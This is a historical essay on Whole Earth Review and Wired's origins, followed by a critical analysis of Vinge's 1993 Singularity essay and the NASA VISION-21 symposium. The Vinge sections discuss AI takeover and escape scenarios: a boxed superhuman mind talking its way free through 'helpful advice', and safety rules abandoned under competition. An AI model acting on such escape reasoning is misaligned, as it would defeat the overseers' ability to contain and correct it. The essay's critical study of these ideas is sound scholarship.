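# Whole Earth Review, 1990 to 1996, and Vernor Vinge's "The Coming Technological Singularity"

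## What was Whole Earth Review in the early 1990s, and how did Kevin Kelly come to Wired?

Whole Earth Review was a small Californian quarterly. In December 1993 it printed "Technological Singularity", an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The Singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models of the future stop working.

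### From catalog to quarterly

The magazine descended from the Whole Earth Catalog, which Stewart Brand started in 1968. The Catalog came out twice a year and recommended the books, magazines, suppliers and gear that Brand thought best for people who wanted to do things for themselves. A supplement soon followed every two months, with articles as well as reviews. In 1972 The Last Whole Earth Catalog won a National Book Award, and one judge quit in disgust, objecting that it was not a book. Brand closed the business while it was still a great success and, according to The Sun's *Picturing the Earth*, set up the Point Foundation to give away the profits. He told the Catalog's story in the Summer 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, which he returned to guest-edit in the twenty-fifth year after the Catalog began.

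In 1974, "having discovered nothing better to do", Brand started over with a magazine, CoEvolution Quarterly. *News That Stayed News* (Kleiner and Brand, 1986) collects pieces from the magazine's run, which lasted until 1984, when Whole Earth Review replaced it. Brand's recipe for both, which he admitted was thin, was to follow an editor's curiosity and stay out of the writers' way.

The publisher was still Point, a nonprofit corporation with an office on Gate Five Road in Sausalito, just north of San Francisco. The magazine sold no commercial advertising. Brand thought this had helped keep it alive, since a recession does less damage to a publisher with no advertisers to lose. Subscribers could, however, place notices in the "Unclassifieds" at the back for a dollar a word. In the Summer 1993 issue, they advertised UFO detectors, hydroelectric parts and an introduction to the game of Go.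 Readers who wanted to give more could buy a supporting subscription, for prices ranging from $50 a year to $10,000 for one that they could leave to their descendants.

Readers and writers also met on the WELL, short for Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, an online service that started in 1985. Members dialed in by modem, paid $15 a month plus $2 for each hour online, and joined "conferences", which were ongoing written discussions of a subject, a few of them private. The magazine's masthead page in Summer 1993 also listed eleven WELL staff. At least one of the articles described below began as an exchange in a private WELL conference.

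### Kelly, Rheingold and the start of Wired

According to Brand, Kevin Kelly, who links the magazine to Wired, was its editor from 1984 to 1990, and Howard Rheingold, a writer on computers and online life, held the job from 1990 onward. The issues support these dates. Kelly signed the opening note in the Summer issue of Whole Earth Review (1990), and Rheingold was signing the editorials by March 1991. The Summer 1993 masthead lists Kelly as one of six contributing editors.

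Kelly's editorship ended about two years before the first issue of Wired. Rheingold, not Kelly, was editor when the magazine printed Vinge's essay that winter, though Brand had invited it. In the Summer 1994 issue of Whole Earth Review, Rheingold handed the editorship to John Sumser, a newcomer from the defense industry whom he described to readers as "a gamble on my part".

Kelly kept writing for the Review after he stepped down, and in 1994 he published the book *Out of Control*. His own *Biography* describes its subject as decentralized emergent systems, in which order comes from many small parts acting on one another with nobody in charge. Much of what he wrote for the magazine between 1990 and 1993 looks like preparation for the book. He reported on a sealed artificial ecosystem, artificial life, evolutionary theory after Darwin, and encryption in computer networks. His 1990 notes from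 an artificial life conference had the words "cheap and out of control" on the cover.

Wired's founders, Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, had worked in Amsterdam on Electric Word, a magazine about technology and language. Kelly called it "the least boring computer magazine in the world", and its publishers adopted the phrase as a tagline, according to *WIRED Magazine, Issue 1* (2023). Rossetto returned to the United States in 1991 with a business plan for a new magazine. Edge reports that he and Metcalfe were then turned down for a year, until Nicholas Negroponte invested $75,000 of his own money. In September 1992 they hired John Battelle as managing editor. He recalled in Battelle Media's *Get Wired* (2025) that Metcalfe interviewed him in New York and Rossetto offered him the job straight afterwards. According to Elon University, the first issue went to the printer in late 1992 and was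 widely released in January 1993. Kelly was the magazine's executive editor.

Kelly's own biography calls him a co-founder of Wired, but most other descriptions do not. Carnegie Council's *Kevin Kelly* calls him founding executive editor and says he helped launch the magazine, and Cyborg Anthropology's *Kevin Kelly* also uses "helped launch". *We Were Wrong*, Wired's oral history of its website, lists Rossetto as founder and Kelly as founding executive editor. Nieman Lab attributes the founding to a group led by Rossetto and Metcalfe, which could include Kelly. But the plan was Rossetto's, and he and Metcalfe found the money and did the early hiring. "Co-founder" loosely describes Kelly's early and important role, but "founding executive editor" is the accurate title.

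Kelly brought people with him to Wired. According to Wikipedia's *Wired (magazine)*, six writers in the first issue had written for Whole Earth Review, including Brand and the novelist Bruce Sterling, who was on the cover. Brand reviewed Wired in the Summer 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, called it the hottest magazine in the country, and mentioned that he wrote for it when he felt like "getting paid decently". He also reported that its premiere had sold out its 150,000 copies. That issue of Whole Earth Review had a circulation of about 35,500, including subscriptions and newsstand sales. Within a year, Wired had more than 100,000 subscribers, according to Karpf's *on wired magazines startup phase*.

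The two magazines differed in their attitude toward technology as well as in size. In the oral history, John Plunkett, Wired's founding designer, recalled that Kelly expected every other publication to be skeptical of technology, and Kelly said he came to see optimism as Wired's competitive advantage. Rheingold was more guarded at the Review. In Spring 1991 he wrote that technology was not the solution to our problems but would be part of any solution, and he was equally unwilling to call it the source of those problems.

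### What the magazine printed about computers

The Summer 1990 issue, from Kelly's last summer as editor, is a fair sample of the magazine. He wrote that it had no planned theme and that he noticed one only in the final week of production: artificial worlds, some of which "seem to be acquiring their own minds and momentum". His lead article described Biosphere II, a glasshouse in Arizona where the builders planned to seal in eight people and about a thousand other species for two years. The ecologists intended to overstock it, expecting to lose perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the species in the first run, and to restock with better guesses each time. A program by the artificial intelligence researcher Ed Fredkin would adjust the pipes and valves with little human attention. Kelly was plainly delighted by the project, but he was also candid about its drawbacks, such as the estimate that each resident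 would have to spend four to six hours a day growing food.

Later in the issue, Kelly ran a four-part debate about nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines molecule by molecule. In "Critique of Nanotechnology", K. Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, debated the writer Simson Garfinkel, and the cover advertised "doubts about ultra-small technology". An ordinary computer magazine might have run a profile of Drexler instead. Kelly followed the debate with Steven Levy's report on the first nanotechnology conference.

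The same issue included Rheingold's *Travels in virtual reality*. Virtual reality is a computer-generated scene that seems to surround the viewer and changes as the viewer moves. In the systems of that period, a person wore goggles or a helmet showing the scene, and a light glove with flexible fiber-optic cables attached. The cables sensed the bending of the hand, so that when the wearer pointed, a drawn hand in the scene pointed too. Rheingold had been touring laboratories since the spring of 1989, from Mountain View in California to Chapel Hill and Seattle, and had watched a near-riot at a trade show where the inventor Jaron Lanier was giving demonstrations in a secret room. EFF's *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace* quotes Lanier's view that virtual reality was the biggest thing since the Moon landing, and adds its own comparison to Columbus. One of Kelly's biographical notes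 credits the Review with being the first consumer magazine to report on the subject. The claim is promotional, but the magazine was certainly early and kept covering it, publishing Richard Kadrey's "Cyberthon 1.0" in its Spring 1991 issue and Lanier's "Music From Inside Virtual Reality" in Summer 1993.

The magazine also gave some space to minds and brains, mostly in its book reviews. The Spring 1991 issue covered Aaron's Code, about a computer program that draws, and The Emperor's New Mind, in which the physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is not computation. It also had an article by William Calvin on predicting eclipses. Calvin, a neurophysiologist, later wrote the reply printed beside Vinge's essay.

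More often, though, the magazine treated computers as a political subject. In the lead article of that Spring 1991 issue, "Highways of the Mind," the journalism teacher Roger Karraker asked who would build, pay for and control a national high-speed data network, who would have access to it, and what people would be allowed to send over it. He contrasted two models. Senator Albert Gore wanted the federal government to treat the network as a national resource and spend public money on it, as it had with the interstate highways. IBM and the telephone company MCI preferred something closer to the private railroads of the nineteenth century, and had already formed a company with a Michigan state agency to run such a network.

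Karraker saw the appeal of the private plan in a year when the federal deficit was near $300 billion. But he pointed out that railroad companies had decided which towns survived and which declined, and that nobody had consulted the towns. He also worried that a corporate owner could censor what it liked, whereas the First Amendment would protect unpopular opinions on a government network. He thought both analogies fell short and hoped for a combination of the two.

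Artificial life brought the magazine closer to Vinge's subject. The term covers attempts to make things, usually programs, that reproduce and evolve as living things do. The Fall 1992 issue of Whole Earth Review opened with a group of articles on it, including Kelly's "Deep Evolution" and two by Levy, one of them titled "A-Life Nightmare". The proposed benefits ranged from self-reproducing factories to microscopic machines that kill disease, but the editorial put the dangers first. It said that physicists had set out to understand the cosmos and ended up building devices for burning civilizations, and that biologists who worked with computers now faced a "Faustian bargain" of their own. It concluded that people outside a few laboratories needed to understand what was coming. This was a familiar kind of warning about knowledge and power, modeled on the atomic bomb, and it did not forecast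 when machines might surpass people.

Kelly's long report on the cypherpunks, in Brand's Summer 1993 issue, is the most substantial of these pieces. The cypherpunks were programmers and civil libertarians who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. Kelly sat in on their monthly meetings near Palo Alto, where some fifteen people worked through the mathematics line by line, and most of them found it hard. He argued that the network has no center or clear edge, so nobody can build a wall around it, and security has to travel with each message instead. He also argued that encryption becomes more useful as more people use it. He called this the Fax Effect, because a fax machine is worthless if you own the only one. Government supercomputers might need a full day to break a single 140-digit key, so they could do little against a hundred million people with different keys.

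He then explained the tools. An anonymous remailer strips the sender's name from a message and passes it on. Chaining two or more remailers makes the source very hard to find. In the cryptographer David Chaum's digital cash scheme, a bank can confirm that an electronic coin is genuine and unspent without learning who paid whom. If someone spends the coin twice, the second payment adds just enough information to identify the spender.

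Kelly objected to Tim May, one of the group's leading figures, that anonymity looked ideal for ransom notes, blackmail and terrorism. May replied that it also served whistleblowers, confessionals and people selling medical information without a license, but he did not address the harms. When May added that encryption would destroy tax collection, Kelly suggested that the tax authorities would fight back with better surveillance. May dismissed the idea, saying that encryption always wins. Kelly adopted the slogan, though his reporting does not quite support it. He conceded that any code can be broken with enough time or money, and he described how pirates had got around the scrambling of satellite television within weeks by cloning valid decoder boxes. His reporting supports a more modest claim, that encryption deters most people from snooping and theft by making them take more time or money.

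"Unthinkable Futures", in the same issue, listed conjectures that Kelly and the musician Brian Eno had traded in a private WELL conference. The Global Business Network, a firm that helped large organizations plan ten or twenty years ahead by writing scenarios, ran the conference. Brand explained in his introduction that scenario planners are limited to what sounds plausible, but real events can be implausible, so planners need a supply of irresponsible ideas. Kelly's first entry was a plague that airline passengers spread to billions of people within a year. His second was that computer power stops doubling on schedule, and more of it is available only at a higher price. Eno proposed replacing elections with a lottery, after which everything improves. These are provocations rather than forecasts, so they shouldn't be scored for accuracy, but it is striking that Kelly, who was so keen on computers,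 included a halt in their progress among the unthinkable futures.

The magazine also gave space to outright critics. The Fall 1993 issue included "The Same Mindless, Stupid Process", an interview with Neil Postman, then the best-known American critic of television and technology. Rheingold wrote "Making the Price of Technology Visible" for the Summer 1994 issue, whose tools section had the motto "Separating fad from contribution". His next piece was titled "Futility in Cyberspace".

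### The Winter 1993 issue

Vinge's essay appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, whose cover subject was the sexual abuse of children. The opening articles listed on the contents page are about teaching self-defense, a mother's fight against a molester, and true and false memories of abuse. Articles on work and business begin on page 28 and cover corporate reform, the management writer Peter Drucker, and French farming. Articles on schooling begin on page 54, including one by John Taylor Gatto with a title that argues for less schooling.

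Vinge's essay starts on page 88 and, with short notices of two of his novels, runs to page 95. Calvin's reply begins on page 96. Together they take up about eleven of the issue's roughly 130 pages. The other entries under "Technology" include an article by J. Baldwin called "Charge!" and reviews of a mechanical pencil and something called Slime.

Rick Cowan, a subscriber from Washington, wrote an angry letter about the issue. He complained that the magazine had given its cover and 23 pages to a subject already on every talk show, when its readers paid for obscure and under-reported subjects. His complaint was not about Vinge's essay on page 88, whose subject met that standard.

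### Money, and what became of it

Point's accounts for 1992 show why the magazine stayed small. Point took in $785,571 that year, about 60 percent of it from subscriptions and a quarter from newsstand sales. Contributions came to less than $25,000. Point spent $817,841, half of it on payroll, and lost $32,270. Writers and illustrators received a total of $26,796, which is useful context for Brand's remark about decent pay. Keith Jordan, the publisher, blamed the loss on about $40,000 spent developing new projects, and said this spending had already led to the offer of a substantial advance for a new Whole Earth Catalog.

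Point's balance sheet was worse than its loss for the year, with assets of $165,995 and liabilities of $578,728. Most of the liabilities, about $501,000, were issues that subscribers had paid for but not yet received. Every magazine carries this kind of obligation, and nobody was going to demand the sum in cash. But Point had already spent the money and needed new subscriptions to print the issues it already owed. Falk Koenemann, a reader in Aachen, had worked this out from how eagerly Point sought renewals. He wrote to ask whether borrowing from next year's income really paid, and told the staff to get their "financial act together".

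Circulation did little to help. Subscriptions stayed near 22,000 from 1990 to 1994. Newsstand circulation fell from 34,150 in Summer 1990 to 12,888 three years later, then recovered to 24,000 in the Winter 1994 issue of Whole Earth Review. By then the new book, the Millennium Whole Earth Catalog, was on sale by mail for $30. The magazine's schedule had also begun to slip. Number 83 is dated June 12, 1994, and number 84, dated November 1, no longer had the word "quarterly" in its publication notice.

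Point was still publishing from Gate Five Road when number 86 of Whole Earth Review (1995) came out on June 21, 1995. It is unclear what happened in 1996. The magazine survived in some form, since Point's board was still publishing a magazine in the summer of 2000, under the shorter name Whole Earth (2000). Its editor was Peter Warshall, one of the ecologists in Kelly's Biosphere article ten years before. Its masthead now listed a phone number for advertising sales.

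## What does Vinge's essay argue, and do the steps follow?

Vinge wrote the essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993, and that version is fuller than the revised text in the magazine. Vinge (1993) opened the symposium version of *The Coming Technological Singularity* by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then explained why he believed this, asked whether anyone could prevent it and, in case nobody could, looked for ways to survive it.

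### Where the idea came from

By then Vinge had held the idea for about a decade. *Singularity*, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes a 2001 interview in which he dated his first use of the term to a panel in 1982. His January 1983 column in the magazine Omni was, he writes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first in-print "fling at the Singularity". In the column he compared the arrival of greater intelligences to the center of a black hole, because nobody could see past it. Writing partly as a novelist, he complained that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) instead uses a field that suspends time, which SF Encyclopedia says carries the story past the period in which the Singularity seems to have happened. The 1993 essay develops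 this writer's difficulty into an argument that gives causes and dates for the Singularity and contends that nobody can stop it.

While preparing the NASA talk, Vinge looked for people who had thought of the Singularity before him, and found a remark in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Vinge wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam reported only what the conversation "centered on", so the word may have been Ulam's own. Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress going very fast, which by itself would produce only a glut of riches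 that nobody properly absorbed. Vinge added that the Singularity must be caused by something smarter than a human being.

The statistician I. J. Good came much closer, stating a good part of Vinge's idea in 1965. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In his next sentence, which Vinge doesn't quote but organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations includes, he wrote that this would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

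Vinge credited Good with the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. His criticism fits the passage he quotes but is unfair to Good, who had written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge also left out the opening claim of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good, his main authority for the runaway, said that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

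### Four routes and a date

Vinge listed four ways to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than people. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain, a route he said little about. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but that follows only if they can fail independently. By his own account, the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would block all three.

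Vinge also bases his date on hardware, extending the steady curve along which computers had improved for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising AI within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

To get a date from the curve, Vinge needed an estimate of hardware parity, the point at which a computer matches the raw processing power of a brain. He reported estimates from a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Some participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, so the gap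 could be as wide as ten orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for illustration, that computer power doubles every 18 months. A gap of three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, takes about ten doublings and closes in 15 years, around 2007. A gap of ten orders takes about 33 doublings and closes in 50 years, around 2042. On the same assumption, Moravec's ten to forty years correspond to a gap of two to eight orders.

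Counted from 1992, Moravec's range puts hardware parity with the brain between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window for the Singularity is almost the same, which may leave too little time for the software, which he expected to be tricky, with many false starts. He also wrote that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If parity comes late in Moravec's range, the window closes before programmers have had the extra time they need. The routes that join people to computers might still fit Vinge's dates, since they don't require a machine equal to a brain. For AI alone, his reasoning supports a window that runs well past 2030.

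Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. If neurons are that powerful, he thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. To his credit, this was a symptom that anyone could later check. (The 50 years in the illustration depend on the trend continuing, which he doubted in this case.) The world would have superb signal processing, but nothing would ever wake up. It would look like a golden age and also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

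He expected the same stall if Penrose was right about human understanding, or if the philosopher John Searle was right that a program could follow rules for handling symbols and still understand nothing. The two arguments have different consequences, though Vinge treated them alike. If Penrose is right, a computer may be unable to do some of what a human designer does, and the runaway could fail for that reason. Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. A machine that understood nothing could still design a better one, which is all Good's explosion requires. Vinge's word "awake" doesn't distinguish what a machine can do from whether it understands.

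### From human level to runaway

Vinge expected progress to speed up greatly once something smarter than people drives it, and to produce still smarter things at ever shorter intervals. He supported this with an analogy to natural selection, which tests designs in the real world and can work only as fast as animals live or die with them. People can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran them faster still, he argued, would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals.

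Vinge used the word "essence" for two different features of the Singularity, superhuman intelligence in one place and the intellectual runaway in another. Superhuman intelligence could exist without the runaway. If the first generation of machines takes two years to design, and each generation designs the next in half the time, the design times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and the total never exceeds four years, however many generations follow. But if each generation is also twice as hard to design as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every generation takes two years and the acceleration disappears. In general, if design speed grows by a factor *s* per generation and difficulty by a factor *d*, each design time is *d/s* times the one before, and the total is finite only if *d* is smaller than *s*.

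Vinge gave no reason to think that difficulty grows more slowly than speed. He wrote that there "seems no reason why" progress would not go on to create better minds on a shorter time scale, but rising difficulty is one, and it is familiar in research. If speed and difficulty grow together, machines still become superhuman and keep improving, but at a steady pace, with no runaway.

The start of the process is also less certain than Vinge suggested. He saw "little doubt" that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they could build a superior one soon after. Good's argument doesn't cover this step, because it starts with a machine already far beyond any person. A machine that only equals one engineer adds one engineer to the many who built it.

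A human-level machine mind may, however, be easy to speed up. That would produce what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs much faster than a human's. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, a mind that ran at human speed on its first computer would run a thousand times faster after 15 years. That is soon in historical terms, but later than Vinge's word "shortly" suggests. Running many copies on many computers could give the machines an advantage earlier.

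Strong superhumanity, a mind that differs in quality as well as speed, takes more than speeding up a human-like mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living." He evidently thought not, unless somebody cleverly rewired the dog first. By the same reasoning, a very fast human mind is still a human mind. He could reply that people, unlike dogs, can study minds, so a fast human-like mind could work out how to rewire itself. That's plausible, but it depends on how hard the rewiring is, which Vinge didn't estimate.

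He also assumed that slow thinking is what holds progress back. His standard example is a mind a million times faster than its keepers, which would do a year's worth of their thinking in about 32 seconds. Suppose a new computer takes a year of thinking and a year of building and testing. The fast mind would finish the thinking in half a minute, but the building and testing would still take a year. The job would take about one year instead of two, so thinking a million times faster would only double the rate of progress.

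The evolutionary analogy makes it easy to miss that a what-if is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and that much of that knowledge comes from slow dealings with the world. Vinge's case is better for software and chip design, where a simulation can often replace the experiment, than for medicine or construction. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* adds that minds beyond the human horizon would still need to deal with everybody else to command physical power. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a superintelligence would have to run physical tests but holds that they would probably not hinder it much. Which view is right depends on how many experiments a better thinker can do without, and an argument about speed alone can't settle that.

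### Bans and confinement

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress would continue. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever forbids one merely lets someone else get it first.

An obvious objection is that nobody gains by winning this race. If a superhuman machine is nobody's tool, governments that believed Vinge would have every reason to stop together. But Vinge could have replied that the advantages come from all the steps before the last one. He also expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". A government that doesn't know which step is decisive will be tempted to go one step further than its rivals. This is a good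 argument that bans are hard to keep, but "It will" is a much stronger claim. It rules out every agreement or disaster that might intervene, and Vinge's own Omni column had allowed for a nuclear war.

Vinge argued that if people cannot prevent such machines, they cannot rely on confinement to keep them safe, because it is "intrinsically impractical". He used the term for two methods proposed by K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology advocate whom the magazine had put into debate in 1990. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat. He proposed to isolate them physically or build rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely.

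Physical isolation is an appealing safeguard against tiny devices. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes the sealed laboratory that Drexler had outlined for nanotechnology research. To a machine a thousandth of a millimeter across, a wall one centimeter thick is like a wall kilometers thick to a person. A mind that gives advice is harder to isolate, because its keepers want the advice to come out. Vinge asked his readers to imagine living under house arrest, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He was sure that over some years of their own time, they would find "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. If a master spends one minute on a message, the prisoner has almost two years to consider the next one.

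This proves less than Vinge concluded from it. He assumed that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on advice they cannot check. Thinking time helps the prisoner invent advice, but the masters still decide what to do with it. Perfect safety and full use are still incompatible, because a mind whose output nobody uses is harmless but worthless, and each use weakens its isolation. It doesn't follow that every compromise between the two is impractical.

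Vinge again used competition to argue against built-in rules, such as the laws Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. He claimed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so people would favor the dangerous models. This has some mathematical basis, since forbidding actions can never improve the best available result. But it can leave that result unchanged if the best action is still permitted. A rule against deceiving the owner, for example, removes an ability the owner never wanted, and may well help the machine sell because people can rely on it.

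Vinge also pictured rules as restraints on a mind that would rather do something else. Good suggested in 1959 that machines be given the aim of serving people, and a machine with that aim has no conflicting aim for rules to restrain. Vinge did not address whether anyone could instill it. He could fairly answer that buyers are not the only competitors, and that an army may want exactly what a safe rule forbids. So the conclusion should be conditional. Rules fail when they reduce ability by more than competitors are willing to accept, which Vinge asserted would always be the case.

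### Extinction, and what might be worse

Vinge wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad." The human race might die out, and even that may not be the most frightening possibility. As an analogy, he pointed to the various ways people treat animals. He thought a world run by superhuman minds would still have work for minds of about human ability, inside devices or as lowly parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Such minds could be the closest things left to human beings.

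His only response to this was a rule he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge loved the idea, but he said most of his friends didn't believe it and conceded that it's hard to say what anyone gains by following it. He couldn't find where Good had written it and asked readers for help in his notes. He attached no likelihood to any of these outcomes, so the passage is a warning about what is possible rather than a forecast.

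### Intelligence Amplification

Vinge then turned to Intelligence Amplification, or IA, his term for reaching superhuman intelligence by joining people with computers and networks rather than building a separate AI. He thought people were already on this route, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also expected IA to be much easier than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and engineers could build on human abilities without first having to find out what a human mind is.

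Vinge made practical proposals, such as letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. He wanted programs that help people make decisions to take guidance from their users as well as give it. He also wanted office networks to let a group work as a single "combination organism", keeping members' expertise separate from their egos. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might reach the Singularity before anything else did.

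Vinge thought a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require placing an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the connection in place, because sticking a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not be enough.

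Vinge had hoped to show that IA was clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not, and claimed only that his proposals might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had remarked that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite". Vinge argued that millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, and that an amplified human would inherit this tendency, while a mind built from nothing might be kinder. This concession damages his case for IA, which rested on starting from human beings, because it makes that starting point the source of the danger.

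### Inevitability and advice

Having called the Singularity inevitable, Vinge told his readers that they were its initiators and had the freedom to "establish initial conditions", just as something small starts even the largest avalanche. These claims are consistent, since an event can be certain while its character is still open. But Vinge thought the Singularity inevitable because competition would defeat any ban, and competition should then also defeat any preference for a gentler but slower route. Advice to choose better initial conditions can therefore work only if the better choice brings little disadvantage or is also the fastest. Intelligence amplification (IA) might qualify, because Vinge thought it the easier route, but he had just given up the claim that it was safer. It is also hard to know which early actions would help if existing models stop working at the Singularity, as Vinge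 acknowledged.

In his last pages, Vinge assumed that everything goes as well as possible. People become their own successors, those who decline to change are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. Even then, he thought, a mind that never grows would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that keeps growing might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it started as. Strongly superhuman minds could also exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink to suit a problem. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate, unchanging minds joined by slow connections. He still expected some ethics to apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth between them.

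Vinge may be right about how such minds would judge one another. Promises, guilt and punishment all depend on a person remaining the same person over time. But the observation doesn't help with the question in his subtitle, how to survive, and he didn't apply it when he called extinction bad and kind treatment a goal. The people who had to choose the initial conditions in 1993 were still separate minds joined by slow connections, so by his own account the old moral frame applied to their choice.

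## How did the essay get from a NASA symposium into the magazine, and what were the first replies?

Vinge presented the essay to an audience of mostly aerospace engineers at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. It took place on March 30 and 31, 1993, at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, near Cleveland.

### The engineers and their guests

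The volunteers at Lewis who organized the symposium also called their group VISION-21. One of them, Marc Millis, explained their thinking in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). A new technology improves slowly until somebody makes a breakthrough, then quickly, and then slowly again as it nears its physical limits. By then, the organizations that mastered it would rather refine it than replace it, and the replacement often comes from outside. The steamship, for example, didn't come from improving sails. The volunteers wanted NASA to have a place to look for replacements. They had already held a symposium on space travel in 1990. At their smaller meetings, they used a worksheet that asked listeners for an idea's good points before its weak ones.

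Herb Schilling of NASA Lewis advertised the 1993 meeting four months ahead on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Schilling (1992), in *Announcement and CFP*, invited papers that "may be considered unconventional or visionary" and already listed Vinge as a speaker. Submissions ranged from a rocket engine simulator to a plan for colonizing the Milky Way. About 75 people attended, most of them from Lewis or its contractors.

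The organizers chose four keynote speakers who were each known in two fields, as Vinge was in mathematics and fiction. Hans Moravec, whose estimate of hardware parity Vinge used, was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and had also proposed using long tethers to move objects between orbits. Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, had spent six weeks in Antarctica testing a remotely controlled underwater vehicle as practice for exploring Mars. Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality, worked on it as both an art and a science.

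On the first day, some of the listeners joined Vinge for a workshop. The half page of notes from it is probably the earliest record of a public response to the essay, and the response was mild. Rob Fisher, a sculptor who used computers to design very large works, gave his own work as an example of people and machines working together, and Vinge agreed. Others asked whether the Internet would divide the general public from the universities, companies and government offices that were coming to depend on it. Vinge and Peter Michaels, a NASA employee, answered that public access was growing, and mentioned the Cleveland Freenet. The notes contain nothing about extinction or loss of control. The participants seem to have taken up Intelligence Amplification, the part of the essay closest to their own work.

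### Moravec's workshop

The second day's discussion was much wilder. Moravec led a workshop called "Pigs in Cyberspace", a play on the Muppets' "Pigs in Space". According to Millis, who took the notes, its premise was that machines would become smarter than their makers between 2030 and 2050, the point that Vinge had called a technological singularity. Vinge's own forecast range ended in 2030, the year the workshop's began. The workshop's dates allow more time for writing the software after hardware parity.

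In his paper for the workshop, Moravec described people giving up their bodies in stages, each of which looks like an improvement. They start by controlling distant robots or simulated bodies through a harness that supplies all their sensations. As their real bodies age, they connect their nerves directly to the equipment, until only the brain is left. When the brain starts to fail, they replace it bit by bit with electronics. Each person ends up as a pattern that can move from one computer to another.

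Moravec argued that such a person would not stay human for long. A human mind, unlike a chess program, needs a body or at least the illusion of one. He wrote that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank. If all minds had to earn the memory and computing time they used, he thought, a person with a simulated body would be like a deep-sea diver plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would drop the simulated body and then replace their own mental processes with better programs bought from the AIs. The result might think very clearly, but Moravec didn't consider it human.

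Moravec's own figures make the handicap look large, but they also give a reason to doubt that it matters. He put a human brain at less than 10¹⁵ bits and assumed that a body and its immediate surroundings would take a thousand times as much, or about 10¹⁸ bits for a person and 10²⁴ for a city of a million. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, they would hold 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ such cities. Nobody would then have to give up a body for lack of space unless competitors had already taken nearly all the memory. The factor of a thousand may also be far too high. Moravec remarked on the panel that a simulation can leave out the inside of a rock until somebody breaks it open.

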